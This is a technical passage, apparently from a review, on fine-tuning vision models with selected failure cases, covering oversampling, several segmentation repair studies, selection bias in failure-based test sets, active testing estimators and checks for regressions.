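When a few hundred failures are mixed with thousands of ordinary images, most training steps don't include a single failure. Oversampling corrects this by drawing the rare images more often. Guo and colleagues, and later a study with more models, gave each image from source c the weight

$$w_c = \frac{N}{\gamma\, n_c + (1-\gamma)\,N}$$

where N is the total number of training images, n_c is the number from that source, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The chance of drawing an image is proportional to its weight. If γ is 0, every weight is 1 and nothing changes. If γ is 1, all sources get equal shares, however small they are.

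The later study had 5,901 easy, 860 medium and 198 hard patches, so N is 6,959. With γ = 0.85, the second term of the denominator is 0.15 × 6,959 = 1,043.85 for every source.

| Source | Images | Denominator | Weight | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,901 | 6,059.7 | 1.15 | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Medium | 860 | 1,774.9 | 3.92 | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| Hard | 198 | 1,212.2 | 5.74 | 2.8% | 10.1% |

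A source's final share is its weight times its number of images, divided by the sum of these products over all sources (about 11,285). If one pass draws 6,959 images, training uses each hard image about 3.5 times and each easy image about 0.7 times on average.

A source's weight stays below 1/(1 − γ), which is 6.7 here, however small the source is, so ten odd photographs would never fill a third of the training, as they would with γ = 1. Repeating examples is still risky. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that repeatedly training a language model's adapter on the same solutions made the skill fragile, so that it lost 13.1 extra points in later training. Replaying the model's own training texts as 6.25% of each batch cut this loss to 1.1 points.

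### Nine models and seven mixtures of kidney images

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Fine-Tuning of Foundational Cell Nuclei Segmentation Models*, tested which reviewed images are worth labelling. (This is not the Wu who led the 2021 survey.) Their study builds on earlier work by Guo and colleagues, in which two students trained by pathologists rated the three networks' predictions on 8,818 kidney patches and an experienced renal pathologist checked the uncertain cases. A prediction was Good if it captured about 90% or more of the nuclei, Medium if it captured 50% to 90%, and Bad if it captured fewer.

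These ratings led to three sources of training images:

- **Easy:** 5,901 patches with pseudo-labels from predictions rated Good.
- **Medium:** 860 patches that were still rated Medium after the researchers had also run newer models. Pathology experts picked them as the most challenging of 1,079 such patches and drew the masks from the original images, without seeing a proposed mask.
- **Hard:** the 198 patches on which all three earlier models had been rated Bad, with expert labels.

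The researchers fine-tuned nine model configurations on each of the seven possible combinations of these sources, for a total of 63 training runs. They fixed γ in advance at 0.85 for the mixtures with easy patches and 0.55 for medium plus hard. They evaluated all the fine-tuned models on the 185 expert-labelled patches from the earlier study, which they kept out of training. The table gives the best of the seven results for each model configuration.

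| Model | F1 before | Best F1 | Gain | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarDist | 0.7380 | 0.8332 | 0.095 | Medium |
| Cellpose-SAM | 0.7816 | 0.8657 | 0.084 | Medium |
| Cellpose 3.0 | 0.6748 | 0.7378 | 0.063 | Easy + medium + hard |
| Cellpose-DINO | 0.7918 | 0.8543 | 0.063 | Hard |
| CellViT (HIPT-256) | 0.7838 | 0.8299 | 0.046 | Medium |
| LSP-DETR | 0.8339 | 0.8725 | 0.039 | Hard |
| CellViT++ (Virchow) | 0.7995 | 0.8338 | 0.034 | Medium + hard |
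| CellViT (SAM-H) | 0.8108 | 0.8423 | 0.032 | Medium |
| PathoSAM | 0.8247 | 0.8386 | 0.014 | Medium + hard |

Each of the nine models beat its starting score with its best mixture. Seven models did best with mixtures that included medium patches, and the other two did best with hard patches alone. Combining easy and hard patches, as in the earlier work, improved eight models but was best for none. Wu and colleagues conclude that medium patches add useful information and that the best mixture depends on the model.

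### How much the kidney results establish

The researchers appear to have picked each model's best mixture by its score on the 185 test patches, which inflates the result. If all seven mixtures were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the seven would score 0.014 too high on average. That would equal PathoSAM's whole gain but only a seventh of StarDist's. The true variation is unknown because the researchers ran each setting once. In the earlier study, training Cellpose on 50, 99, 149 and 198 failures gave F1 scores of 0.535, 0.644, 0.567 and 0.581, so scores in some settings may vary by much more than 0.01.

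The count of seven in nine is also weak evidence on its own. Four of the seven mixtures contain medium patches, so if chance alone decided the best mixture for each model, medium patches would appear in at least seven of the nine about 18% of the time. The evidence against easy patches is stronger. They also appear in four of the seven mixtures, but in only one of the nine best, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. These odds are only approximate because the nine models share a test set and some of their design. Easy patches may help less possibly because a prediction can miss up to a tenth of the nuclei and still be rated Good. In a patch with 200 nuclei, training on the pseudo-label may then teach the model to ignore up to 20 of them.

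The comparison also confounds number with difficulty, since there were more than four times as many medium patches as hard ones. At the 20 minutes per patch that Guo and colleagues estimated, labelling the 860 medium patches would take about 287 hours, and the 198 hard ones 66 hours. A fair comparison would have used 198 patches of each kind for training.

The study also didn't include a comparison model trained on randomly chosen patches with expert labels. These models were not built for kidney tissue, so almost any well-labelled kidney patches might have helped them. The test patches come from the same collection of slides as the training patches, so the gains are little evidence of how the models would perform on tissue from another laboratory, or of whether they forgot other organs. This matters for the protections described above, because expert-labelled patches alone did best for eight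 of the nine models, but the test couldn't detect whether leaving out the old data made the models worse elsewhere.

It is common to label only the worst failures, as the repair study did, but these results are a reason to question that practice. Patches were classed as hard based on three older models. When the researchers ran newer models on 2,091 of these patches, 1,301 of the predictions became Good, 782 were Medium and eight were Bad. For a current model, many of the medium patches may be the more relevant failures. They are also more common, so improving them raises an average score more. When the earlier study kept the best of the three ratings for each patch, 26% of patches were Medium and 6% were Bad. Some of the worst images may also be too faint or blurred for experts to label reliably.

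Yet LSP-DETR, the strongest model in the study, and Cellpose-DINO did best when fine-tuned on hard patches alone. The 287 hours of medium labels gave these two models no benefit that the test could detect. A team with time to label 100 images can first train one copy of its model on the 50 worst images and another on 50 with middling ratings. It can then compare the copies on held-out validation images to decide which kind to label in the remaining time. The screening scores already identify both groups, so this needs no extra review.

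### Replaying the model's own training failures

A team can also look for failures among the images it has already labelled. *Evolving Error States* did this for ultrasound lesions, using a Dice threshold of 0.7. The method keeps the original network frozen and replays the failures to help train three more networks, which correct the original network's mask in sequence. The first recovers lesions that the mask misses almost entirely, the second adds missing parts, and the third removes false regions.

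Each network k proposes a new mask Q, and a gate G between 0 and 1 decides at every pixel how much of it to accept:

$$M_k = (1 - G_k)\,M_{k-1} + G_k\,Q_k$$

If the current mask gives a pixel a lesion probability of 0.1, the proposal gives 0.9 and the gate is 0.8, the new value is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, so the pixel becomes part of the lesion. With a gate of 0, the pixel stays unchanged. After the third correction, a small classifier estimates whether the changes made the mask worse, and if so, it restores the original. This step added only 0.13 points of Dice on one dataset and almost nothing on another.

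The researchers divided the test images by the original network's score. The hard group includes the very hard one.

| Dataset | Group | Images | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI (breast) | Easy, 0.7 or above | 107 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| | Hard, below 0.7 | 22 | 42.6 | 53.7 |
| | Very hard, below 0.5 | 9 | 17.0 | 35.8 |
| TN3K (thyroid) | Easy | 512 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| | Hard | 102 | 42.9 | 49.4 |
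| | Very hard | 53 | 26.0 | 34.8 |

The easy images hardly changed, as one would hope with a frozen network. On a third dataset, where the network had almost no hard failures left, the average rose by only 0.1. Overall, Dice rose from 81.2 to 83.8 on BUSI and from 81.8 to 83.7 on TN3K. However, the TN3K groups, weighted by size, average 82.6 rather than 83.7, which would make the gain 0.8 points instead of 1.9.

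Part of the gain on hard images comes from how the researchers chose them. They picked the images on which one network did worst, and another network will usually do better on those because it fails on different images. A larger version of the same network, trained in the ordinary way, had a lower overall score on BUSI (78.8) but reached 29.0 on the nine very hard images. So a network that is worse on average could produce 12 of the 19 points gained on those images.

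The replay itself seems to matter. On the very hard BUSI images, the full method scored 35.8, compared with 19.0 without replay and 19.5 without the artificially damaged masks that it also trains on. Neither replay nor the damaged masks did much alone, but there were only nine images, so one or two large corrections could account for most of either difference.

This method needs no new labels, so it is worth trying before paying for any. But it can only find failures that occur in the existing training data. If that data contains no cars seen from above, replaying failures can't teach the model about such cars. A strong model may also fit its training images so well that few fall below the threshold.

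### Using human corrections as critic signals

*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* uses people's corrections more directly. A person sees the model's mask with the likely errors highlighted, selects a wrong region with a tool that picks up similar neighbouring pixels, and assigns the right class. The study calls this person a critic, because the correction also points to a cause, such as the model taking every blue area for sky. The training loss has three parts:

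$$L = L_{\text{seg}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{cf}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{prop}}$$

The first is the ordinary segmentation loss over the whole image. The second, the "counterfactual" loss, averages over the corrected pixels only. If the corrections cover 1% of an image, each corrected pixel counts 0.5/0.01 = 50 times extra. In practice, this works much like the oversampling weight above, applied to pixels instead of images, and it uses no information about why the model was wrong.

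The third part spreads corrections to other images. The system finds the five most similar regions elsewhere in the training data and applies the same correction if the similarity is at least 0.85 and two kinds of features agree. Otherwise, it can ask a person to confirm. After people had corrected 50 images, the system made 62% of the edits automatically. The study doesn't report how many of the automatic edits were right, and a wrong one would spread like any other bad pseudo-label.

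The main test used 480 images from 80 outdoor monitoring sites, six per site. All six views of a site went into the same split, so the 20% of images used for testing show sites that were not used in training. Scores are mIoU percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model | ADE20K | Cityscapes | Monitoring sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 48.6 → 51.3 | 74.2 → 77.0 | 59.7 → 68.5 |
| SAM | 44.8 → 47.1 | 71.5 → 73.9 | 56.2 → 65.0 |
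| Mask2Former | 50.5 → 52.9 | 76.1 → 78.4 | 61.4 → 69.3 |

The split by site and the repeated runs make this a more careful test than the one in the kidney study. But the baseline models had trained on public benchmarks without human feedback, while the repaired ones also learned from corrected images of the monitoring sites. Training on any labels from those sites might have produced much of the gain. The researchers describe comparisons with active learning and other ways of correcting masks, but the accuracy table doesn't include them. They also say that removing the second or third part of the loss made the results worse, but they give no scores.

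The clearest benefit is speed. Correcting an image took 24 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for refining it with clicks and 95 seconds for labelling every pixel. For the 336 training images, that is 2.2 hours of correction instead of 8.9 hours of full labelling. Because people started from the model's mask, some of its boundary errors may have survived, as happens whenever annotators correct a proposed mask.

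| | Kidney nuclei | Ultrasound lesions | Monitoring sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the failures | New patches that people rated | Labelled training images | Predictions that people corrected |
| New human work | 1,058 expert masks, about 350 hours | None | 24 seconds per image |
| Protection for the old model | Easy patches in some mixtures | Frozen network and gates | Ordinary loss on whole images |
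| Gain | 0.014 to 0.095 in F1 | 0.1 to 2.5 points of Dice | 7.9 to 8.8 points of mIoU |
| Missing comparison | Randomly chosen patches with expert labels | The same added networks trained on other replayed images | Equal time spent on ordinary labels from the same sites |

The gains aren't comparable because the three studies used different measures and started from models of different quality. A sensible order is to replay training failures first, then try quick corrections, and then pay for expert masks where errors remain.

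### What to do when the repair goes wrong

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score on ordinary images falls | Forgetting, or a shifted class balance | Add more old data, lower the learning rate, and check which classes lost most |
| The score rises only on the failures used in training | The model memorised those images | Stop earlier, weight the failures less, and label more examples of each cause |
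| A second round brings nothing | The search finds no new failures, or the model can't learn from them | Count the failures among the newly screened images |

A model can get worse on some images while its average score stays the same. For example, if 60 of 1,449 validation images each lose 0.2 in IoU and 240 others each gain 0.05, the mean doesn't change. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work on language models that found such losses on individual examples while the overall score held steady. A team should therefore compare each image's score before and after the repair and look at the images whose scores fell most. If these drops share a cause, such as the model now labeling cows as horses, including a few dozen ordinary images of that kind in the mixture may be enough to correct them.

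The third symptom has two possible explanations. Suppose 60 of the 100 images selected in the first round were failures, but only 10 of the next 100 are. The repair could be complete, but the search has probably found all the failures that its competing models can reveal, so the team should first try a competitor that was trained differently.

If 60 of the next 100 images are still failures, the search is finding failures but the training isn't fixing them. If the model's score stays low even on the failures it was trained on, the learning rate may be too small, too many layers may be frozen, or the labels may contradict one another. A second expert can check for contradictions on 20 of those images. If the model scores high on its training failures but other failures don't improve, the team needs more examples of each cause of failure.

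Later rounds of fine-tuning should also include the images from earlier rounds, as the repair study did. Zhao and Chen trained Cellpose on a large mixed dataset, then on the original images, and finally on the stained tissue. Its IoU on the original images fell from 0.762 after the second stage to 0.160 after the third.

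## Testing whether a repair reaches images nobody reviewed

The reviewed failures are poor evidence of whether fine-tuning worked, because the model has trained on them. The pool also holds other cars seen from above and failures with different causes, but the large majority of its images are ones the old model already handled well. The team may also want to use the model on pictures from another camera or hospital. Fine-tuning can help on some of these groups and do nothing or cause harm on others. A claim that the model improved can therefore refer to any of the five groups, and each needs its own test images.

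### Five claims and the images that test them

| Claim | Images that test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better on the reviewed images | The images used for fine-tuning | The ten car photographs in the training mixture |
| Better on new images of the same failure type | Unreviewed images that fit the same description | Other cars seen from above |
| Better on other failure types | Failures whose causes are absent from the fine-tuning images | Sheep in snow |
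| Better on another source or site | Images from another camera, city or hospital | Street scenes from a city outside the training data |
| No worse on the old test set | The original validation images, scored before and after | The 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC |

To test a repair on new images of the same failure type, a team can use its description of the suspected cause to find them, as long as it settles the wording before fine-tuning. It should also remove near-duplicates of the fine-tuning images, because web pools often contain several shots of one scene, and a model that memorised one would get the others right too. To test the repair on other failure types, the team can sort the reviewed failures into, say, ten causes, fine-tune on images from eight and test on the other two. The repair study's newly selected test images mixed familiar causes with new ones, so its gain alone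 doesn't show that the repair works on new images with familiar causes or that it works on new causes.

Success on the reviewed images is especially weak evidence for the other claims. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three of the claims separately for image classifiers. They studied model editing, which changes a trained model just enough to correct one particular example. They found examples by searching Flickr photographs using maximum discrepancy, comparing a classifier with a stronger one of the same design that had also learned from images paired with text. The search produced 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each for one kind of confusion, such as volleyballs that the weaker classifier mistook for basketballs. Two more groups contain AI-generated images, 860 in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 under stage lighting.

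For each image in a group, the researchers edited a fresh copy of the model until it classified that image correctly, then tested the copy on the group's other images. A group of 100 images gives 9,900 tests. Most editing methods corrected the single image nearly every time. Correcting the rest of the group was much harder, and edits that did so tended to change unrelated predictions too. The researchers' method, which trains a second network to choose the weights to edit, balanced these two goals best among the methods compared. Even so, when it changed fewer weights, it preserved unrelated predictions better but corrected less of the group.

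Editing with two or three images from a group worked better than editing with one, so a repair that uses ten images per cause may fix more of the images nobody reviewed. The images in a group also share a type of confusion but not necessarily its cause, so correcting the model on one volleyball image may do little to correct it on another.

### Why a score on selected failures is not a failure rate

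ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers get wrong, shows how selection distorts a score. Its creators collected user-tagged photographs, ran a ResNet-50 classifier on them, and deleted those it classified correctly or got wrong with low confidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that ResNet-50 scores 0.00% on the remaining images, while the same kind of network gets about three quarters of ordinary ImageNet images right.

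When a test set contains only images a model got wrong, the model's score starts at zero and can only go up, so almost any change to the model looks like a repair. Li and colleagues trained several classifiers for ten more passes through ordinary ImageNet images, none of them from ImageNet-A, enlarged to 800 × 600 pixels.

| Classifier | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used to filter the images) | 0.00% | 3.91% | 3.9 points |
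| SE-ResNet50 | 6.17% | 7.28% | 1.1 points |
| ResNeXt101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 1.6 points |
| SE-ResNeXt101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 1.2 points |

The three classifiers that were not used in the filtering gained between 1.1 and 1.6 points. ResNet-50 gained more than twice as much, probably because some of its original mistakes were narrow ones that disappeared once its weights changed a little. A team will see the same effect if it tests a repaired model on the images where the old version did worst.

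ImageNet-A remains useful for comparing classifiers that weren't used to filter its images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced the collection, showed that other classifiers also perform poorly on the images. EfficientNet-B7, for instance, scores 84.4% on ordinary ImageNet and 38.09% on ImageNet-A.

In a large pool, the images left out of the selection are the bigger problem. The repair study's selection rule flagged 1,843 of about 40,000 web photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that the target model fails on 60% of the flagged images and 5% of the others, and that a repair halves the failure rate among the flagged images but raises it to 6% among the others.

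| | Images | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,843 | 1,106 (60%) | 553 (30%) |
| Not flagged | 38,157 | 1,908 (5%) | 2,289 (6%) |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 3,014 (7.5%) | 2,842 (7.1%) |

The selection rule works well in this example, since a flagged image is twelve times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one. But about 63% of the failures are in unflagged images, because most images are unflagged. On a test set of flagged images, the repair appears to cut the failure rate from 60% to 30%. In the whole pool, the rate barely changes, because about 380 new failures offset most of the 553 that the repair removed.

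Weighting each image to offset its chance of selection, a common correction for uneven selection, can't work here because the rule always takes the images with the largest disagreement. A flagged image had a 100% chance of selection and an unflagged one had none. Each flagged image therefore has a weight of 1, and the estimated failure rate is 1,106/40,000, or 2.8%. This is a valid lower limit, but it omits the 1,908 failures among the unflagged images.

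### Estimating the failure rate with a weighted random sample

The solution is to give every image in the pool some chance of review. Reviewers can still see more of the suspicious images, provided the team knows each image's chance. The inverse-probability estimator of the failure rate is then

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

where N is the size of the pool, S is the set of reviewed images, e is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the image had of entering the sample. An image with a chance of 1 in 95 stands for 95 images.

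In the pool above, a team could review 200 random flagged images and 400 random unflagged ones:

| | In the pool | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found | Failures they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,843 | 200 | 9.2 | 120 | 1,106 |
| Not flagged | 38,157 | 400 | 95.4 | 20 | 1,908 |

The weighted estimate is 3,014/40,000, or 7.5%, which is correct. Without the weights, it would be 140/600, or 23%. Reviewers only judge whether each prediction is bad, without drawing masks. At 7 seconds per image, the rate in the repair study, reviewing 600 images takes 70 minutes.

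Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, brought this idea to the evaluation of machine learning models. Their version draws images one at a time without putting any back, and can change the probabilities after each label. The m-th of M reviewed images gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where q is the probability of drawing that image from those still left. The estimate is the average of each reviewed image's loss (its error, by whatever measure) times its weight. If every remaining image is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and all the weights are 1. For the first of 600 images from a pool of 40,000, an image with twice the equal probability gets a weight of 0.51, and an image with half of it gets 1.98.

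Good probabilities also make the estimate more precise, and the best choice is to make each image's probability proportional to the model's loss on it. For example, if four images have losses of 3, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. If the draw picks the image with a loss of 3, the estimate is that loss times a weight of 1/(4 × 0.75), which equals 1. If it picks the image with a loss of 1, the weight is 1/(4 × 0.25) and the estimate is also 1. A single label therefore gives the exact average, but setting these probabilities requires knowing all the losses beforehand.

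In practice, a second model, which Kossen and colleagues call a surrogate, predicts where the tested model's loss is likely to be high. To estimate accuracy, they draw each image with probability proportional to 1 minus the probability that the surrogate gives to the tested model's answer, which resembles selecting images on which models disagree. They trained a ResNet-18 on only 250 images of clothing and then estimated its loss. Drawing images by the model's own entropy gave worse estimates than drawing them with equal probability. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler classifier, which helped because it made different mistakes. This agrees with what Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found about differently trained models.

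With normal amounts of training data and a group of similar networks as the surrogate, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as equal-probability sampling on the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The researchers set a minimum sampling probability for every image so that confident errors by the surrogate can't produce enormous weights.

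The estimate's precision still depends on what share of the failures is among the flagged images. In the pool example, the 600 weighted reviews give a margin of about 2 percentage points either side of 7.5%, nearly the same as 600 random reviews would. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged images, so reviewing 540 of those and only 60 flagged ones would narrow the margin slightly, to 1.8 points.

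For segmentation, active testing is simplest to use for estimating the share of failed images or the average per-image score. To estimate dataset-level mIoU, a team would have to weight the counts of correct and incorrect pixels before dividing. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) cites MetaAT, a version of active testing for dense recognition tasks, which include segmentation.

### Images that get worse

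In the pool example, the repair caused failures on images that the old model had handled well. These are called regressions. To count them, a team has to run both models on the same images. Suppose it reviews 1,000 random images and gets these results:

| | New model right | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 915 | 10 |
| Old model fails | 30 | 45 |

The failure rate fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, with 30 images repaired and 10 regressions. The 960 images on which the two models did equally well or badly don't affect the difference. If b is the number of repaired images, c the number of regressions and n the size of the sample, the change and its standard error are

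$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the improvement is 2.0 points, more than three times its standard error of 0.63. If the team had tested the old and new models on different sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would have been 1.1 points, and the same improvement could easily have been luck. The repair study never scored its original model on the later test sets, so it missed the smaller standard error that comes from testing both models on the same images.

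A test with 30 images can still detect a large repair. If 11 of the 30 go from bad to good and 2 go the other way, an ineffective repair would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. But a test this small can't show that a repair is safe. Even if none of the 30 images gets worse, the true regression rate could still be almost 10%. In the example pool, where the old model was right on about 37,000 images, that would be about 3,500 new failures, more than the old model had in total.

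Thirty images also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 12 of them fail, the rate in the population they came from is probably between 25% and 58%.

A team looking for regressions should therefore sample mainly from images that the selection rule never flagged. In the pool example, 1% of those became failures, so a random sample of 600 of them would contain about six regressions. Finding that many regressions and no repaired images would be fairly good evidence of harm. Measuring the drop in the overall failure rate, from 7.5% to 7.1%, would take at least 5,000 random images.

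The old test set may be too easy to reveal regressions. Yang and colleagues found that most of ImageNet's validation images lie far from the point where a classifier's prediction would change. They therefore collected 2,071 borderline images from three validation sets and checked how many predictions stayed the same after the model was edited. In segmentation, a team could do the same with validation images that scored just above its failure threshold.

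Borderline images make regressions easier to find but exaggerate how common regressions are. This selection bias is the opposite of ImageNet-A's. A model that only just got these images right will get some of them wrong after any further training, even training unrelated to the repair. The team can measure this effect by fine-tuning another copy of the model on the old data alone and counting its regressions on the same images.

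An image can also cross the failure threshold with almost no change in IoU, for instance from 0.61 to 0.59, so the team should record the size of each change as well. A loss of 0.4 on one pedestrian deserves more attention than twenty losses of 0.02.

### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing the repaired model with the original measures everything that happened during fine-tuning. To learn whether the selected failures were responsible, a team has to train other copies from the same starting weights:

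| Copy | Trained further on | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | The starting point |
| Old data only | The original training images | The effect of more training |
| Random images | Old data and 100 random pool images with masks | The effect of any new labels from this source |
| Selected failures | Old data and 100 selected failures with masks | The effect of selecting failures |

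The gap between the last two copies is the improvement due to selection. It can be much smaller than the gap between the original and the repaired model, as it was with the class-name images of Gao and colleagues.

Selecting failures also takes screening time, so a comparison that gives both copies the same number of hours of human work is closer to the decision a team has to make. Each copy needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data will disagree on some images.

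Diagnosing the cause of failures can also bring large gains without training on any of them. Li and colleagues ran 100 random ImageNet-A images through a tool that highlights the parts that most influence a classifier's answer. On about 70% of the misclassified images, the highlighted area didn't overlap the object, which suggested that backgrounds were misleading the classifier. They then trained object detectors on ordinary ImageNet images with bounding boxes, so that the model located objects before naming them. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 7.43% to 22.31% for ResNeXt101 and from 38.09% to 45.74% for EfficientNet-B7.

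Researchers use ImageNet-A only for testing, as Li and colleagues note. Training on part of it and testing on failures from elsewhere would show directly whether learning from such images carries over, but the closest evidence comes from studies that selected their own failures.

### Image quality, from artificial to real distortions

Wang and Ma trained an image quality model on selected failures and also tested it on images from another source. The model uses only the image being rated, while the nine competing methods also use the undistorted original, which makes the task easier. The pool contained 100,000 distorted images, made by applying different kinds of blur, noise, compression and colour change to 10,000 photographs.

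They selected images in pairs using gMAD (group maximum differentiation), which applies Wang and Simoncelli's MAD competition to existing pictures. In each pair, as in MAD, one model scores the two pictures equally and the other scores them far apart. If people clearly prefer the picture that the second model scored lower, both models were wrong. Each round allowed up to 12 pairs for each combination of five quality levels, nine competing models and two roles (scoring the pictures equally or far apart), or up to 1,080 pairs. Fifteen people rated every selected image on a scale from 0 to 100.

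The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the model puts the images in the same order as people do.

| Test images | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly selected pairs, target model | 0.633 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| The same pairs, nine competitors | 0.615 to 0.814 | 0.482 to 0.730 | 0.499 to 0.773 |
| SPAQ (smartphone photographs) | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.633 |
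| KonIQ-10k (other real photographs) | 0.403 | 0.523 | 0.533 |

The first two rows use different images in each column, like the test sets in the repair study. All nine competitors scored lower on the second set than on the first even though they never changed, so part of the target's lead probably comes from the selection here too.

The real photographs are better evidence because the images stay the same across the columns, and nobody selected them to expose a model's failures. Both scores rose, although the model had trained only on artificial distortions. But a correlation of 0.533 is far below the 0.87 the model reached on artificially distorted images like those in its training, so most of the difficulty with real photographs remained.

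Wang and Ma also gave a copy of the model extra training on the old data, without the selected images, but they tested it only on the four old test sets. The gains on real photographs therefore have no such control. On the old test sets, the two models performed about equally after two rounds, each with the higher rank correlation on two sets. After the first round, the model trained on selected images scored below its starting point on two sets (0.805, down from 0.822, on one of them), but it recovered in the second.

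The evidence that a repair reaches new images of the same type is anecdotal. The model had overrated severely darkened pictures, and after training on one of them, it lowered its score for another, unrated one from 69 to 52. The researchers picked this example themselves, and they don't report how many dark pictures' scores improved or worsened.

### Other hospitals

Hospitals stain tissue with different chemicals and scan it with different machines, and models learn these differences along with the biology. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) tried to remove ten pathology encoders' dependence on these differences. The encoders are networks that turn small patches of tissue images into features. Success was measured with a robustness index, which is high if patches with similar features share a tissue or cancer type and low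 if they merely come from the same hospital.

Fine-tuning raised the index for all ten encoders, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. The clearest test used lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals that the fine-tuning data didn't include. Before fine-tuning, the features of the Phikon-v2 encoder grouped the image patches by hospital and did not separate tumour from normal tissue. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the groups matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the tumour labels at 0.00. After fine-tuning, they matched the hospitals at 0.01 and the tumour labels at 0.67.

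The repair didn't work equally well for every encoder. Phikon, an older encoder, still had an index of only 0.24 on the Dutch images after fine-tuning. Segmentation scores, measured on separate benchmarks, rose for four encoders and fell slightly for six. The two encoders with the lowest initial scores gained the most, 4.7 and 4.6 points. Phikon-v2 had the largest gain in robustness of all ten encoders but also lost the most in segmentation, 1.2 points.

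Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, and a 43% gain in overall performance. The 43% comes from the encoders' ranks among twenty models, and the underlying scores changed much less. For instance, the average correlation in predicting gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. They also acknowledge that their index doesn't measure how well a model does its final task at a new hospital. No one scored segmentation at the five Dutch hospitals, so the study supports only part of the claim about other sites.

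The fine-tuning used no labels and no failure cases, so a model can become more robust to new hospitals without expert review. This method was designed for that purpose, and ordinary fine-tuning might not have the same effect. Still, if a team repairs a pathology model with reviewed failures and it then improves at another hospital, the team should compare it with a copy trained the same way without those failures.

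One of the encoders improved well before its last layers. After fine-tuning, it could match patches of the same tissue from different scanners about eight layers earlier. The researchers infer that correcting only the final features would reduce the differences between scanners but not remove them. A team that freezes the encoder and trains only the decoder may therefore fix errors at its own hospital but keep most of the errors that a new scanner causes.

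Tests across hospitals also have fewer independent cases than images. A thousand images from one new hospital show how a model performs there, but little about how it will perform at the next. Three of the five Dutch hospitals used the same scanner, and the original Phikon-v2 put their images in one cluster, so the test has only three cases for questions about scanners. Even with five independent hospitals, a repair with no effect would improve the score at all five by chance about once in 32 tries.

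### How the studies compare

The table below covers the five claims and the two controls for each study that retrained or fine-tuned a vision model. Studies that only find or describe failures, such as those by Yan et al., Singh et al. and Johnson et al., changed no model, so they make none of the claims. The work by Carion et al., Jeon et al. and Zalevskyi et al. on producing or correcting whole training sets is mainly relevant to ordinary test scores. A dash means a study's main results include no score for the claim, and "mixed" means one test set contained both familiar and new types of failure.

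Only Gao and colleagues tested four of the claims and compared their model with one trained on ordinary new images, and their model was a classifier with six classes. None of the segmentation repairs has a control with randomly chosen images. The studies that have one, by Lüth, de Carvalho and Mirzaee and their colleagues, trained models from few labels instead of repairing strong ones. ClaSP PE beat both random baselines on four datasets not used to develop it, but this shows only that the selection method carries over to new tasks when a new model is trained on each.

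| Study | Reviewed images | Same type, new images | Other types | Another source or site | Old or ordinary test images | Random-image control | Old-data control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair study (web photographs) | – | Pictures only | Better, mixed | – | 0.006 lower | None; entropy instead | None |
| Wang and Ma (image quality) | – | Pictures only | Better, mixed | Better on real photographs | About the same | None | Yes, on old test sets only |
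| Gao and colleagues (AdaVision) | – | Better | Better | Better | Same | Yes, class-name images | None |
| Yang and colleagues (model editing) | Nearly all fixed | Partly better | – | – | Some harm on borderline images | None | None |
| Guo, Wu and colleagues (kidney nuclei) | – | Better with the best mixture, mixed | In the same test set | – | – | None | Partly, easy patches |
| *Evolving Error States* (ultrasound) | – | Better, mixed | In the same test set | – | Easy images about the same | None | Partly, a version without replay |
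| *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* | – | Better, mixed | In the same test set | Better at new sites in one collection | Better | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues (hidden bicycles) | – | Better on all bicycles together | – | – | – | None | Yes, all bicycle images |
| Zhao and Chen (cells) | – | Better on new tissue images | – | – | Large loss without replay | None | None |
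| Lüth and colleagues (ClaSP PE) | – | – | – | Method rerun on four new datasets | Better on average | Yes | – |
| de Carvalho and colleagues (clicks) | – | – | – | Method rerun on two cities | Close to full masks | Yes, random pixels | – |
| Mirzaee and colleagues (detection) | – | – | – | – | Better at first, then nearly equal | Yes, a random start | – |
| Kim and colleagues (low budgets) | – | – | – | – | Better than other selection rules | – | – |
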